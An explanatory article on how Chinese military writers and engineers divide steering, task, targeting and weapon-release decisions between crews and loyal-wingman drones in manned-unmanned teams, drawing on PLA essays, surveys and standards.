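# Manned-unmanned teaming and loyal wingmen in Chinese military writing

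## What manned-unmanned teaming is and which decisions it divides

Manned-unmanned teaming (有人/无人协同) is the use of crewed and unmanned platforms together in one mission, with people on the crewed platform or at a command post directing the unmanned one. The platforms can be aircraft, ships or ground vehicles. In the air, a typical team is a fighter with one or more drones flying ahead of it. An unmanned aircraft built for this role is called a loyal wingman (忠诚僚机).

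The case for such teams rests on a division of labor. According to *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), by the American research organization CNA, many Chinese articles credit people with combat experience, intuition and the art of command, and drones with low cost, a lack of fear and the ability to close in on a target. In the concepts CNA summarizes, the crewed fighter commands the drones from beyond the reach of enemy weapons. This distance makes the decision to fire a problem, because the drone is near the target and may carry the weapon, while the crew is far away and relies largely on a radio data link for information about the target.

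Three aircraft come up throughout the Chinese discussion. The J-20S is the two-seat version of China's J-20 stealth fighter, and its rear-seat operator can manage drones while the pilot in front flies and fights (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S*). The GJ-11 is a tailless stealth attack drone. In November 2025, the air force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service (Global Times, 2026, *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*). The FH-97A is a loyal wingman from Feihong, a company within the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. For years the public had seen only display models, but *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) describes a full-size airframe and images of it taking off from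 a runway.

### How a wingman differs from a remotely piloted drone and from a swarm

A person in a control station flies a remotely piloted drone. Some drones need two or more people, because flying the aircraft and operating its payload are separate jobs. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* (Lv, Ran et al., 2024), a survey by engineers at Beihang University and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, describes remote piloting as still the main way of controlling drones. The survey argues that this arrangement is too slow for a fast-changing battle and that the control station will inevitably move from the ground into another aircraft.

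Moving the station isn't enough, because a fighter crew has its own aircraft to fly and can't also steer a drone throughout the mission. The drone therefore has to do more on its own. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the PLA's National Defense University write in PLA Daily (2023) that it should keep its place in the formation, avoid threats and carry out the crewed platform's orders with relative autonomy. They add that the unmanned platforms of the day fell short of this.

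Zhao and Lü also distinguish teaming from traditional coordination, in which a drone enters an area at a planned time and carries out its own part of the plan. In a team, the platforms exchange information directly, and the crewed one plans for and controls the whole formation. Zhao and Lü don't think teaming is always better. An air-defense radar unit that received raw drone data would have to process it alongside its own, so they would prefer that the drone's control station filter the data and pass it to a joint intelligence center.

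A swarm differs from a crewed-unmanned team in that its members coordinate mostly with one another, by rules about what their neighbors are doing, and it needs no crewed aircraft. The two ideas overlap, however. Lv and colleagues treat control of a crewed-unmanned formation as a branch of swarm control. One method they review, pinning control, steers a few key members and lets the links between aircraft carry the effect to the rest of the group, which they compare to leading an ox by the nose. A fighter crew could in principle direct the movement of a large group this way, but the method does not address who approves an attack.

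Labels such as "loyal wingman" don't reliably show which decisions people make and which the aircraft makes. Chinese state television expects the GJ-11 to become the most effective loyal wingman for the main combat aircraft. But according to Global Times, the same coverage describes operators controlling the entire flight from a command cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front. This is remote piloting, although the drone may operate differently beside a J-20S in the future.

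### Five decisions in one strike

Suppose a J-20S leads two drones against an enemy air-defense radar. The fighter stays beyond the range of the missiles the radar guides. One drone listens for radar signals and the other carries bombs.

A person or a machine has to steer the drones, which means controlling their heading, height, speed and place in the formation. Steering ranges from making continuous stick inputs to setting a single waypoint that the autopilot turns into a course.

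Task assignment gives each drone a job, such as scouting, jamming or attacking. The crew may have assigned these jobs before takeoff, but if the listening drone breaks down, someone must decide whether the bomber takes over its job or returns to base. Task authority is the power to assign and change these jobs.

Now the listening drone detects three emitters. Its software rates one as the radar, one as a decoy and one as a weather station. Target selection means picking the emitter to attack. The ratings don't settle that choice, but they will weigh heavily on whoever makes it, since the crew can't see the site directly.

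Weapon release is the decision to allow a bomb to be dropped on a given target, and release authority is the power to make that decision. It is separate from the mechanical act of opening the bay doors, which a computer can do on cue. The approval can be narrow or broad. A crew can approve one bomb on one radar, or attacks on any radar of a certain type inside a marked area for the next ten minutes. In the second case, the crew has approved the attacks, but the drone chooses the target and the moment.

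Abort is the decision to call off the attack, for example because the radar has gone silent or a bus has pulled up next to it. A crew that holds only the power to abort has much less control than one that holds the power to release, though people sometimes treat the two as equivalent. If the crew is busy or the enemy has jammed the data link, a drone that needs permission will hold its fire, while one that fires unless stopped will fire. The difference is greatest in heavy jamming, which both sides are planning for.

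After the bomb lands, the first drone films the site so someone can judge the damage. If the antenna is still turning, the team returns to task assignment, and a second bomb needs a new approval unless the first approval was broad enough to cover it.

### Holding some of the decisions and not others

One person doesn't have to make all five decisions. In PLA Daily, Zhao and Lü grade teams by how much of the unmanned platform the crewed side controls. At the lowest level, the crewed side only receives data from the drone's sensors. At the next it also controls the payload, and at the highest it controls both payload and movement. (NATO's standard for drone control systems uses a similar scale with more levels.) Zhao and Lü reject the idea that higher levels are better, giving the example of a long-range reconnaissance drone working with an artillery or missile unit on the ground. The unit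 receives the drone's data directly and uses it to decide on the strike, plan the fire, guide weapons to the target and assess the damage, while a control station in the rear flies the drone. They argue that having to fly the drone would only distract the fire unit and might make the strike worse.

Here the people who steer are not the people who decide to fire. The division is clear because the weapon belongs to the ground unit. If the drone carries the bomb, the ladder becomes ambiguous. "Payload" can mean a camera or a weapon, and Zhao and Lü use the word for both, so control of the payload might or might not include the authority to release a weapon.

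An air-to-air example in Lv and colleagues spreads the decisions more widely. A command center plans the operation, and the drone's ground station plans the drone's mission before takeoff. The crewed aircraft takes control of the drone only after both have flown to the combat area, where they carry out joint detection and attack. The survey's summary of this model lists detection and attack as a single item, with no separate step for approving a shot. Engineering descriptions often stop at this level of detail, which is not enough to infer who holds release authority.

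One practical reason for splitting the decisions is workload. Zhao and Lü worry that a person who flies one aircraft while replanning for several will make mistakes or fall behind. They want software to do the fast, repetitive work, leaving the formation commander to make high-level decisions and confirm key events. They don't say which events count as key, though weapon release would be an obvious candidate.

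The data link also affects which decisions a person can make. Lv's team reports a control scheme that lets a group of vehicles coordinate over a single-bit connection. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that steering may need very little data. A person who has to judge whether a blurry shape is a missile launcher needs pictures, and needs them before the launcher drives off. As the link gets worse, people may be able to keep some control over steering for longer than they can give informed approval of targets. Lv and colleagues list finishing the mission after a loss of communications among the field's unsolved problems.

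### In, on and outside the loop

Chinese authors commonly sort human control into three categories, named for the person's position relative to the loop from observation to action. In the first, "human in the loop" (人在环中), a person controls the unmanned system remotely throughout. In the second, "human on the loop" (人在环上), the system acts on preset instructions and a person steps in when needed, including for strikes. In the third, "human outside the loop" (人在环外), the system carries out combat tasks based on its own understanding of the commander's intent.

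In English-language debates about autonomous weapons, "in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack, even if the machine does all the flying. The Chinese category is stricter because it requires continuous human control. A drone that flies itself, finds a target and then waits for permission would be in the loop by the common English usage but on the loop by the Chinese one.

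The middle category is therefore broad, and most of the difficulty about firing arises there. It includes a person who "steps in for strikes", whether the attack needs that person's permission or will go ahead unless they intervene. It also includes command by intervention, in which a commander lets the unmanned partner proceed and acts only at chosen moments. The category can also describe work that involves no firing. Lv and colleagues use an on-the-loop design to illustrate task and route planning, in which one layer of software deals with the pilot, a second coordinates the drones, and a third deals with the drones' own autonomous systems and adjusts how much control each side has. A system could be on the loop for route planning and still require a person to act before any weapon is fired.

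The same survey sorts teams by how much the drone decides. In a fully centralized team, the drone supports the crewed aircraft. In a partly centralized one, the crewed aircraft helps the drone make decisions. In a team without a center, the drone decides for itself and the two are equals.

A scheme from 2023 divides human control into three stages: human-operated, human-machine coordinated and autonomous. The practice that Lv and colleagues call the main one, with operators at a ground station, belongs to the first stage. More recent commentary goes somewhat further but does not describe the autonomous stage as reached. In Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026), the military commentator Song Zhongping describes two forms that teaming may take in future air combat. In one, crewed aircraft control drones that attack, scout and guide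 weapons at longer range. In the other, drones with highly advanced AI accompany fighters as genuine wingmen, which he said in November 2026 were still in development. The FH-97A's test flights don't contradict him, because they show only that the airframe flies and his doubt is about what the aircraft can decide.

### Who writes about teaming, and what their evidence can show

PLA officers and teachers at military academies such as the National Defense University write about how to command manned-unmanned teams, often in the military press. Engineers at defense companies and at universities with defense ties, including Lv's team, publish methods and surveys. Commentators such as Song explain new aircraft on state television and in state newspapers. These groups read one another's work, so a claim that appears in both a newspaper and a journal may have only one origin. For example, *Manned/unmanned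 aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), cites control theory and research on decision-making with "limited intervention" by the human, but also PLA Daily reports on drones guiding helicopter attacks.

Each kind of source leaves gaps about who can authorize a weapon's release. Essays by officers and academy teachers show who they think should approve a strike and what they fear from delegating that decision or withholding it, but not what the software of a fielded drone permits. Chinese studies of American programs show which arrangements the analysts noticed and perhaps admired, but not whether China has adopted them. Engineering papers can specify exactly where a person's approval enters, sometimes with a formula, and simulations can test whether such a rule works under conditions the designers chose, but squadrons don't have to follow either.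 State media commentators discuss real aircraft, but they mostly describe crew roles. They say the rear-seat operator "assigns targets", for example, without making clear whether that includes permission to shoot. Exercises and footage come closest to showing actual practice, but the approval itself is a word on the radio or a press of a key, which is easy to miss. Global Times names the two operators who scored a first-round hit in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike, but doesn't say who authorized them to fire.

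## How PLA officers describe the crewed commander's role

CNA summarizes concepts in which the crewed fighter commands the drones. These concepts come from Chinese writings analyzed by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body. Orders can range from changing course to destroying an air-defense site, so we can't tell who decides to fire just from knowing who sends the order.

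Zhao and Lü, of the National Defense University, are more specific in PLA Daily. They want the mission to define a starting state, an end state and constraints on what happens in between, and the drone to work within those limits. In the strike on an enemy radar, the starting state might be two drones in formation 60 kilometers ahead of a J-20S, and the end state a destroyed radar and both drones back in formation. The constraints could include a corridor the drones must not leave, a time limit and a ban on firing until the crew gives permission.

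Authority to release weapons would fall under that last constraint, but Zhao and Lü describe the constraints only in general terms. They don't list firing among the functions the drone would perform automatically, though it could still fall under the relative autonomy they want the drone to have in carrying out orders.

They also want drones that come close to crewed aircraft in speed, altitude and the ability to withstand hard turns, with weapons suited to combat in a team. The platforms of 2023 fell short here too, and developers had built them to separate technical standards, which made it hard to put them in one formation with crewed aircraft. The essay describes the hoped-for drone as both a strong "partner" and an extended "arm" of the crewed platform. This leaves room for a drone that only follows orders, as "arm" suggests, and for one that uses some judgment, as "partner" might imply.

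### Command by intervention

Orders of this kind suit command by intervention, in which the commander steps in only at chosen moments. The commander's release authority depends mainly on whether those moments include the one before firing.

The definition allows at least three variants. In the strictest, the drone searches the area, rates what it finds and proposes a target, but the crew must approve every shot before the drone fires.

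A looser variant gives the crew a veto. The drone announces that it will fire in fifteen seconds and does so unless someone stops it. It again senses and fires, but here it also makes the decision, which the crew can overturn if it has the time and information to object. Fifteen seconds is very little time for a rear-seat operator who has just looked up from another drone's display, though it may be plenty for one who has been watching the target for several minutes.

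In the loosest variant, the crew intervenes only to change the task. It might redirect the drones from a radar to a missile launcher and leave the attack to them. The drones then sense, decide and fire within limits that the crew may have set earlier or that planners on the ground may have written before takeoff.

All three can fit the Chinese category of a human on the loop, although the last comes close to placing the human outside the loop. An officer who recommends command by intervention therefore has not specified who should authorize a shot.

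Someone also has to choose when decisions go to the crew. If the crew sets these points in advance, for example at the edge of the target area and again before weapon release, it knows when a decision will come. Alternatively, the drone could alert the crew when its software detects something important or uncertain. That would spare the crew many interruptions, but the software would then determine which decisions reach a person, and it might not send an alert if it assigned high confidence to a wrong assessment of a target.

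### A drone guides the crewed aircraft's missile

In 2022, researchers linked to the PLA's Air Force Command College listed missions for teams of crewed and unmanned aircraft. In one, the crewed aircraft fires a missile and a drone guides it. In another, the crewed aircraft supplies target data to a drone, and the drone fires.

Guidance is necessary in the first mission because the target moves during the missile's flight. If a fighter shoots at an aircraft 120 kilometers away and the missile averages 1,000 meters per second, the flight takes two minutes. A target flying at 250 meters per second covers 30 kilometers in that time, and the small radar in the missile's nose may find it only over the last 15 kilometers or so. Until then, the missile flies toward a predicted meeting point, and something has to keep correcting the prediction.

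The mission might run as follows:

1. The drone flies ahead, detects the target and measures its position, course and speed.
2. It sends this track to the fighter over the data link.
3. The crew judges whether the target is hostile and decides whether to shoot.
4. The fighter launches the missile toward the predicted meeting point.
5. The drone keeps following the target and sends corrections, either through the fighter or directly to the missile.
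6. The missile switches on its own radar and homes in.

The drone provides the sensor data, and the crew decides whether to fire from their own aircraft. The crew clearly controls weapon release because the fighter carries the missile, which can't launch without an action in the cockpit unless designers deliberately automate that action. The fighter can also keep its radar off, which makes it harder to find, and can turn away after launch if the drone sends corrections directly to the missile.

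The crew's decision still depends on the drone. If the drone misidentifies an airliner as a bomber, the crew may have no independent way to find out. Even a one-degree error in the drone's measurement of direction will misplace a target 60 kilometers away by about a kilometer.

After launch, the drone can affect which aircraft the missile hits. If two aircraft cross paths and the drone's tracking software confuses them, the drone could keep sending corrections, but for the wrong aircraft, and the missile would follow them. The drone's error would then change the target of a shot that a person approved, even though the drone has no release authority.

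The crew may also find it difficult to abort the attack once the missile is in flight. If the crew tells the drone to stop sending corrections, the missile can still fly to the last predicted point, switch on its radar and find whatever is there. To abort reliably, the crew needs a command that makes the missile turn away or destroy itself, and a working link to send it over. If the fighter has turned away and left guidance to the drone, that link may run through the drone.

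### The crewed aircraft supplies the target and the drone fires

The reverse mission follows from where Chinese concepts place the fighter. If the fighter stays out of range of enemy missiles, and both sides' missiles have about the same range, its own missiles can't reach the enemy either. It needs a longer-range weapon or something else to carry the weapon forward.

In this mission, the crewed aircraft detects the target with its own sensors and sends the track to the drone. The drone, which may have its radar off, moves into range and launches. Who decides to launch depends on what the crew sends with the track.

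The crew can send the drone an explicit order to fire at a target. The drone's computer then works out when the target is within range, opens the weapons bay and releases the missile. The crew keeps release authority even though the drone may be many kilometers away. Alternatively, the crew can send only the target's track, and the drone can apply a rule it received earlier, such as permission to attack any hostile aircraft in a given area. The drone then makes the final decision, but it relies on a human or a computer aboard the fighter to label the aircraft hostile. A description that says only that the crewed aircraft "provides target information" could refer to either arrangement.

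Even with an explicit order, the drone has to identify the same target as the crew. The fighter might detect a bomber with an escort two kilometers to its left, and the crew might approve an attack on the bomber. The drone then has to match what its own sensor detects to the track it received. If the bomber and escort have turned in the meantime, it may pick the escort. The fighter and drone need a shared way of describing position, time and identity, so the different technical standards that Zhao and Lü complain about become a practical danger here.

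The crew's approval may also be out of date by the time the drone fires. If the drone needs another 40 seconds to get within range, the target may have turned for home by then, or a friendly aircraft may have flown into the missile's path. Designers could make approvals expire, or require the drone to request approval again just before launch. Either rule gives the crew firmer control, but the drone loses the chance to fire when the crew's answer arrives late.

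The airframes for this second mission may already exist. *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, published by the defense publisher Janes, describes four combat drones from Beijing's military parade of September 3, 2025 (Kadidal, 2025). The Chinese announcers said all four were designed to operate as loyal wingmen, and each appeared to have an internal weapons bay. China's State Council Information Office had said that everything in the parade was in active service, but Janes judged that the two largest drones were likely prototypes for operational testing. A weapons bay shows that a drone could fire, but not whose permission it would need.

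### Centralized and hierarchical coordination

When a commander directs several drones, how an order reaches them matters as well as its content. Chen and Stewart (2025) found two command structures in the Chinese literature on teaming, centralized and hierarchical coordination.

In centralized coordination, the crewed aircraft directs each drone. If a J-20S leads six drones, all six report to its crew. This structure makes it easier to keep release authority with a person. Before a drone fires, it sends the crew a request showing the target, and the crew approves or refuses. However, the same crew must handle every request, and if all six drones reach their targets together, the requests will arrive at the same time.

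In hierarchical coordination, the crew directs some of the drones through lead drones. It might direct two lead drones, each of which manages two others, instead of directing all six itself. The lead drones handle spacing, routes and the division of work within their groups.

The fighter's crew can keep release authority in this structure. A drone at the bottom would send its request to its lead drone, which would forward it to the fighter, and the answer would come back the same way. This takes four transmissions instead of the two needed in the centralized structure. To save time and data link capacity, the lead drone might also condense what it forwards, so that the crew would still approve the shot but with less information, such as "radar, 90 percent confidence" instead of the image.

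The crew could also let the authority pass to a lead drone. For example, the crew might tell it to silence the air defenses in a valley with three emitters. The lead drone assigns one emitter to each aircraft in its group, including itself, and times the attacks so that the bombs land together. If the crew has already approved each emitter as a target, the lead drone exercises only task authority, deciding which drone attacks which target. If the crew has approved only the general task of silencing the valley's air defenses, the lead drone also chooses what to destroy, and in practice it holds release authority for the group.

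A centralized structure does not necessarily prevent this. A crew can send the same broad permission directly to all six drones and then let them act without further orders. The structure shows how orders travel and makes some arrangements quicker or easier than others, but we would still need the wording of the orders to know who decides to fire.

The crew's superiors may also keep some approvals for themselves, and the way China organizes its drone units complicates this. Several of the parade drones carried serial numbers that Kadidal links to a unit at Hotan airbase in Xinjiang, a test site for new aircraft. Janes believes that this unit reports directly to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military command body, rather than to a regional theater command. It may report there only because of its testing role. But if such a unit lent drones to a theater command's fighters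 in wartime, someone would have to decide whether the fighter crew's permission was enough.

### From "unmanned in support" to "humans in support"

The stated goal in this literature is to move from "unmanned in support", where crewed platforms do most of the fighting and drones help them, to "humans in support", where drones do most of the fighting.

The idea belongs to a larger Chinese discussion of "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), war in which artificial intelligence is central. Masafumi Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies reviewed this discussion in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), a paper on how the PLA sees the military impact of AI. PLA writers describe a future in which drones are at the center of the fighting and people withdraw from the front to the rear, where they decide strategy and command campaigns.

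Commanding a campaign means directing many connected operations toward one aim, a much broader task than approving a missile shot against one aircraft. Read literally, this forecast keeps people in charge of the war but does not specify who, if anyone, approves each shot. An officer at a rear command post could do so over a data link, but an officer running a campaign would have little time for it.

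In the same discussion, however, Iida reports that PLA writers expect "human-machine collaborative decision-making" to become the main form of command, with AI and human commanders making up for each other's weaknesses. If this applied to individual strikes, a person would still take part in them, but if it applied mainly to planning and staff work, people and AI could write the plan together and the drones could carry it out alone.

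Another author, Chai Shan, forecasts that autonomous systems will not replace crewed ones. This view overlaps a good deal with "humans in support", since crewed fighters could keep flying with every formation while their crews did less and less of the fighting. The two views disagree about whether the crew stays near the battle. If Chai is right, someone will be close by to consult, perhaps over a short-range link that is harder to jam than one to a distant command post.

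Neither view establishes who has the authority to release weapons. A person in a supporting role might have to approve every shot, and a pilot who leads from the front might have approved every attack in an area before takeoff. "Support" describes how much of the work people do, and deciding to fire may be a very small part of that work.

Two academics at the PLA Ground Force's Command College, Bai Chengsen and Xie Jiangming, wrote about unmanned systems in the state-controlled newspaper Guangming Daily on the day of the 2025 parade. As Kadidal summarizes the article, they expect drones with AI and fast data connections to observe wide areas, respond quickly, and help the PLA build an integrated combat system that relies on automation and puts fewer of its own people in danger. The article also covers unmanned systems on land and at sea, and swarms that mix different types of unmanned vehicle.

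Bai and Xie's argument leans toward "humans in support", since they value automation partly for keeping soldiers out of harm's way. A commander who wants a quick response also has a reason to remove steps between detection and attack, including human approval. But in Kadidal's account, Bai and Xie don't conclude that human approval should be removed, and Kadidal mentions no rule for approving fire. A drone can also respond quickly without using a weapon, by sending a warning or moving its sensors.

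### Teaming and the *Science of Military Strategy*

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* does not discuss manned-unmanned teaming, so it provides no support for any of these ideas. Foreign analysts often read this National Defense University textbook as a guide to official Chinese thinking.

The 2020 textbook does not show that the PLA lacked interest in the subject, because books of this kind treat war at a very general level. Iida explains that an earlier work with the same title, published by the PLA's Academy of Military Science in 2013, breaks war down into matter, energy and information. A rule on which crew member approves a missile launch would more likely appear in the PLA's combat regulations, which are not public. The textbook also came out three years before Zhao and Lü, who teach at the university that produced it, published their detailed essay on teaming.

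Because of this omission, the 2020 textbook is not evidence that command by intervention, or either of the two command structures, is official doctrine. They are proposals by officers and academics, and some may reflect internal guidance while others reflect only their authors' views.

*有人-无人协同空战运行范式及智能决策架构* (吕, 丁 and colleagues, 2026) is a paper on how crewed-unmanned teams should operate and make decisions in air combat. The researchers, from the Air Force Engineering University, a PLA unit and two other universities, write that the field still lacks a systematic analysis of how such teams work in typical kinds of air combat, and that the technical research is fragmented. They propose starting with the role of each aircraft, working out what information the aircraft must exchange, and deriving from that the decisions for which the team needs technical support.

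## Chinese arguments for and against letting the unmanned partner fire on its own

The Chinese arguments for giving drones more freedom are mostly practical. Radio links fail, air combat moves quickly, and one pilot can attend to only so many aircraft. The arguments for keeping a person in charge are based on the mistakes drones make and on the law. Several of the arguments for more freedom are strong when applied to flying the drone or assigning it tasks, but much weaker when applied to letting it fire.

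### Jammed and silent data links

According to CNA, Chinese analysts consider drone swarms fragile because they depend on satellites and data links that nobody can guarantee in wartime. An enemy can destroy parts of the network with missiles or jam the signals.

The crew may also want to stay off the radio. Lv and colleagues point out that a crewed aircraft trying to slip past enemy defenses has to keep silent to avoid early detection. If a J-20S constantly sent steering commands, an enemy listening post could detect the signals.

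Radio silence and jamming are both good reasons to let the drone fly itself. Silence is a weaker reason to let it fire, because steering by hand takes a constant stream of commands, while approving a shot takes one short message. The drone has to send a picture first, but that transmission exposes the drone and not the fighter. Jamming is harder to get around because if it blocks the picture, the crew can't judge the target, and the drone must either give up the shot or fire unsupervised.

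An unsupervised drone has only its own sensors, and according to CNA, Chinese analysts worry that terrain, smoke screens and dummy targets can block or confuse those sensors in ways a human eye could see through. The human eye may help less than they suggest, because a pilot 100 kilometers away sees the smoke through the drone's camera and has no better view than the drone's software. The pilot helps only by knowing something the drone doesn't, such as where the enemy put its decoys last week, or by being better at working out what a poor picture shows. Lv's team believes people have that second advantage. In their comparison, drones read a situation more precisely and consistently, while people understand it better and adapt better to new surroundings, though they get tired.

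Deceived sensors matter much less for steering than for firing, since a drone can keep formation while mistaking an inflatable radar for a real one. An enemy able to jam the link around a radar site can probably also lay smoke and set out dummies, so the drone is most likely to be cut off where its sensors are least reliable.

### The speed of combat

According to a 2021 essay in PLA Daily, armed forces took about three days to get from observing a target to acting on it in the Gulf War in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones that could both find and strike targets brought the interval close to zero. The essay concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow.

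The figures don't show that removing the person caused the gain. The best-known drone of the 2020 war, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, has a ground crew that fires its missiles. It was fast because one aircraft carried both the camera and the weapon, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit.

A PLA Daily article from December 2021, *有人/无人机如何协同作战* (on how crewed and unmanned aircraft fight together), also attributes delay to the route orders take. A fighter and a drone at the front can't exchange information directly, so they coordinate through the drone's control station and one or more levels of headquarters. The article proposes a direct link between the two aircraft and a gradual transfer of control to the fighter. In the intermediate stage, the rear station still flies the drone, but the fighter can be authorized to control the drone's weapons and use it as a "flying ammunition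 depot". In the most advanced stage, the rear station hands over full control of the drone after takeoff, then monitors it and steps in if necessary.

This speeds up a strike by moving release authority to someone closer to the fight, but it also leaves both the fighter crew and the rear station with some power over the same weapon. If the crew orders an attack and the station objects, the article's wording suggests that the station could take over, but the article gives no procedure for this.

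Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, a translated article from the Chinese navy's newspaper, extend the speed argument to firing. They argue that unmanned forces that make their own decisions can attack targets as they find them, without waiting for commands. Zhao appears to be the same Zhao Xiangang who, with Lü Cong, wanted the formation commander to confirm key events. The two positions are compatible if the commander approves a type of target in advance, or if a routine shot doesn't count as a key event. The second reading would leave the commander with much less control.

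How much the delay for human approval matters depends on the fight. Two fighters flying straight at each other at 300 meters per second each, starting 60 kilometers apart, will meet in 100 seconds. A crew that takes ten seconds to approve a shot uses up a tenth of that time. Ten seconds hardly matter against a radar that has been in the same place all week. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for air combat and for defense against incoming missiles, and much weaker for the planned strikes on air defenses that appear often in Chinese teaming concepts.

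Another essay, in PLA Daily (2020), treats speed itself as a danger. It warns that human supervision of both tactical and strategic decisions could weaken greatly or disappear. It describes an automated war in which AI quickly locks onto targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers. The other side would have less time to respond, and both would be more tempted to strike first. Countries might build such systems anyway, the essay explains, because no great power wants to risk falling behind a rival. One drone bombing one radar would be a much smaller event, but a mistaken shot early in a crisis could still start a fight that neither government wanted.

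The other objection to fast machine decisions is that the machines can't improvise. CNA finds articles in Chinese technical journals arguing that China's unmanned weapons may respond poorly to unfamiliar surroundings, situations or attacks because the country's autonomous technology is inadequate. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve that makes a similar point about AI in general. According to the article, AI works within preset algorithmic limits and its responses often lack originality, while a human commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.

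Inflexible software affects steering as well as firing, since a drone that can't recognize a new kind of trap may fly into it. But bad steering usually means losing a drone, while a bad shot may kill people nobody meant to attack.

According to The Week, the PLA Daily article prefers an arrangement in which humans plan and AI executes. If firing counts as execution, this arrangement could let a drone choose when to attack, and perhaps what to attack, without further human approval once planning is over.

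### One pilot and many drones

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), from Beihang University and the company that builds the J-20, write in *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* that a pilot controlling drones has too many decisions and operating tasks. They propose a framework built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Chinese researchers had the same worry long before such models existed. In *The simulation of the human-machine partnership in UCAV operation*, Litan, Xue and Song (2008) had several operators each supervise three simulated combat drones in an attack on enemy air defenses. They compared maximum manual control, high autonomy and a flexible arrangement in which the authorization for each task could change. The flexible arrangement performed best, which counts equally against doing everything by hand and giving the drones as much freedom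 as possible.

Zhao and Lü share this worry, warning in PLA Daily that overload could throw a formation into disorder. As a remedy, they cite a foreign control system that lets an air mission commander manage several drones and alerts the commander to confirm the next step at key decision points. They say this improves the team's performance without adding to the commander's workload.

Pilot overload may also justify letting drones fire without approval, depending on how many requests arrive at once. If a pilot needs 20 seconds to look at a picture and decide, the second of two simultaneous requests waits 20 seconds, which is tolerable in most strikes. When six drones reach their targets together, the last request waits 100 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 200 meters per second to cover 20 kilometers.

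Letting the drones fire on their own is the obvious way to relieve an overloaded pilot, but planners can also space out the firing requests, assign some to a second crew member, or send fewer drones. Automating the steering also helps, because it frees the pilot's attention for approvals. A pilot may therefore be able to direct more drones than they can properly judge shots for. If planners consider only how many drones the pilot can direct, the pilot may begin approving shots out of habit.

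Taking the overloaded commander out of the decision wouldn't end the disorder either. The 2020 PLA Daily essay warns that many AI systems operating in the same area make the environment more complex, and that accidents become more likely when those systems interpret it differently. It adds that an enemy can feed them corrupted data. If one drone identifies an emitter as a radar and another identifies it as a decoy, a person or another system has to settle the disagreement before either drone drops a bomb.

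### When the link fails after the crew has approved an attack

In the earlier example of the radar strike, the drone is 60 kilometers from the enemy radar, about five minutes' flight, when the J-20S crew approves one bomb on the target. Two minutes later, jamming cuts the drone's link to the crew. Two minutes after that, the radar stops transmitting and three trucks park beside it. They may be carrying soldiers who have come to move the radar, or villagers who have stopped to ask for fuel.

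The drone could hold its fire and circle until the link returns, but this would leave it exposed near an air-defense site. It could fly home, but then the enemy would have defeated the attack with a jammer. Or it could act on the earlier approval and bomb a scene the crew has never viewed.

The closest thing to a published rule is the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), a voluntary standard for drones, ground vehicles and boats drafted by universities and companies. It says a unit that drops off the network must be able to carry out its preset task alone, using stored knowledge and its own sensor data. If the unit loses communications, it can switch automatically to a predefined degraded mode that keeps the basic task going.

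That comes closest to continuing. But the standard has no rule on weapon release, and designers could decide that a cut-off drone's "basic task" is to return home. Its list of payloads includes "release devices" without specifying what they release, which could be bombs or medical supplies.

The institute's companion standard on terminology (2025) defines "failure handling" as the system's response to both lost communications and sudden changes in the environment. The system should respond quickly and take effective measures to protect the continuity, safety and reliability of its task. The definition doesn't rank these goals, although in the example continuity favors dropping the bomb and safety favors holding it.

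Lv and colleagues describe finishing the mission after the link fails as an unsolved problem, but leave aside whether the drone should still finish it. They also write that research on handling unexpected events in crewed-unmanned teams is badly lacking, even though such events are common in combat and strongly affect its results. The 2021 article on air teaming offers one partial safeguard, the rear station that watches and steps in. This helps if the enemy has jammed only the fighter's link to the drone, but the article provides no fallback if the rear station has lost contact as well.

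None of these texts contains an instruction for an armed drone to hold its fire or return when the link fails. The standard supports, in general terms, continuing a preset task. None of the texts covers what the drone should do if the scene has changed since the attack was approved.

A crew could attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing the bomb only if the radar is still transmitting and no other vehicle is within 100 meters. In the example, the drone would then hold its fire, as the crew would probably want. However, the drone would have to detect the trucks itself, possibly through smoke, and an enemy who learned the rule could protect every radar by parking a truck next to it. Looser conditions would make that trick less useful but increase the risk to the villagers.

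### Orders that a machine can read

Such conditions have to reach the drone in a form its software can use. Zhao and Lü propose a control system on the crewed aircraft that would identify what the commander intends, convert it into task instructions the unmanned platforms can recognize, and send each platform its own. They present this mainly as a way to reduce the commander's workload.

The 2025 standard breaks a similar process into steps. The software works out an order's purpose, constraints and priorities. It ranks the targets, divides the mission into small tasks, groups the vehicles, then generates several plans and improves them.

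Suppose the crew wants the radar on the ridge silenced before the main strike arrives, without harm to the nearby village. A machine-readable version might specify a type of emitter, a search area, a deadline of 14:20, a minimum confidence of 90 percent and an 800-meter no-attack circle around the village. These numbers fix in advance what a human wingman could decide on the spot. If the radar were 790 meters from the village, the drone would hold fire even if the village were empty, though a human pilot might attack. If the radar were 810 meters away beside a crowded market, the drone would attack, though a human pilot probably would not.

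This moves human judgment earlier. The commander, or the programmer who chose the default values, decides what counts as a good enough target before anyone knows what the drone will find. The advantage is that people can think about the limits calmly, a legal adviser can check them, and the order records what the commander allowed. But nobody looks at the actual scene and asks whether the limits still make sense.

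Machine-readable orders can still require human approval before the drone fires. Under the proposal, the drone could fire on its own only if the order included permission to fire or the software inferred that permission from a phrase such as "silence the radar".

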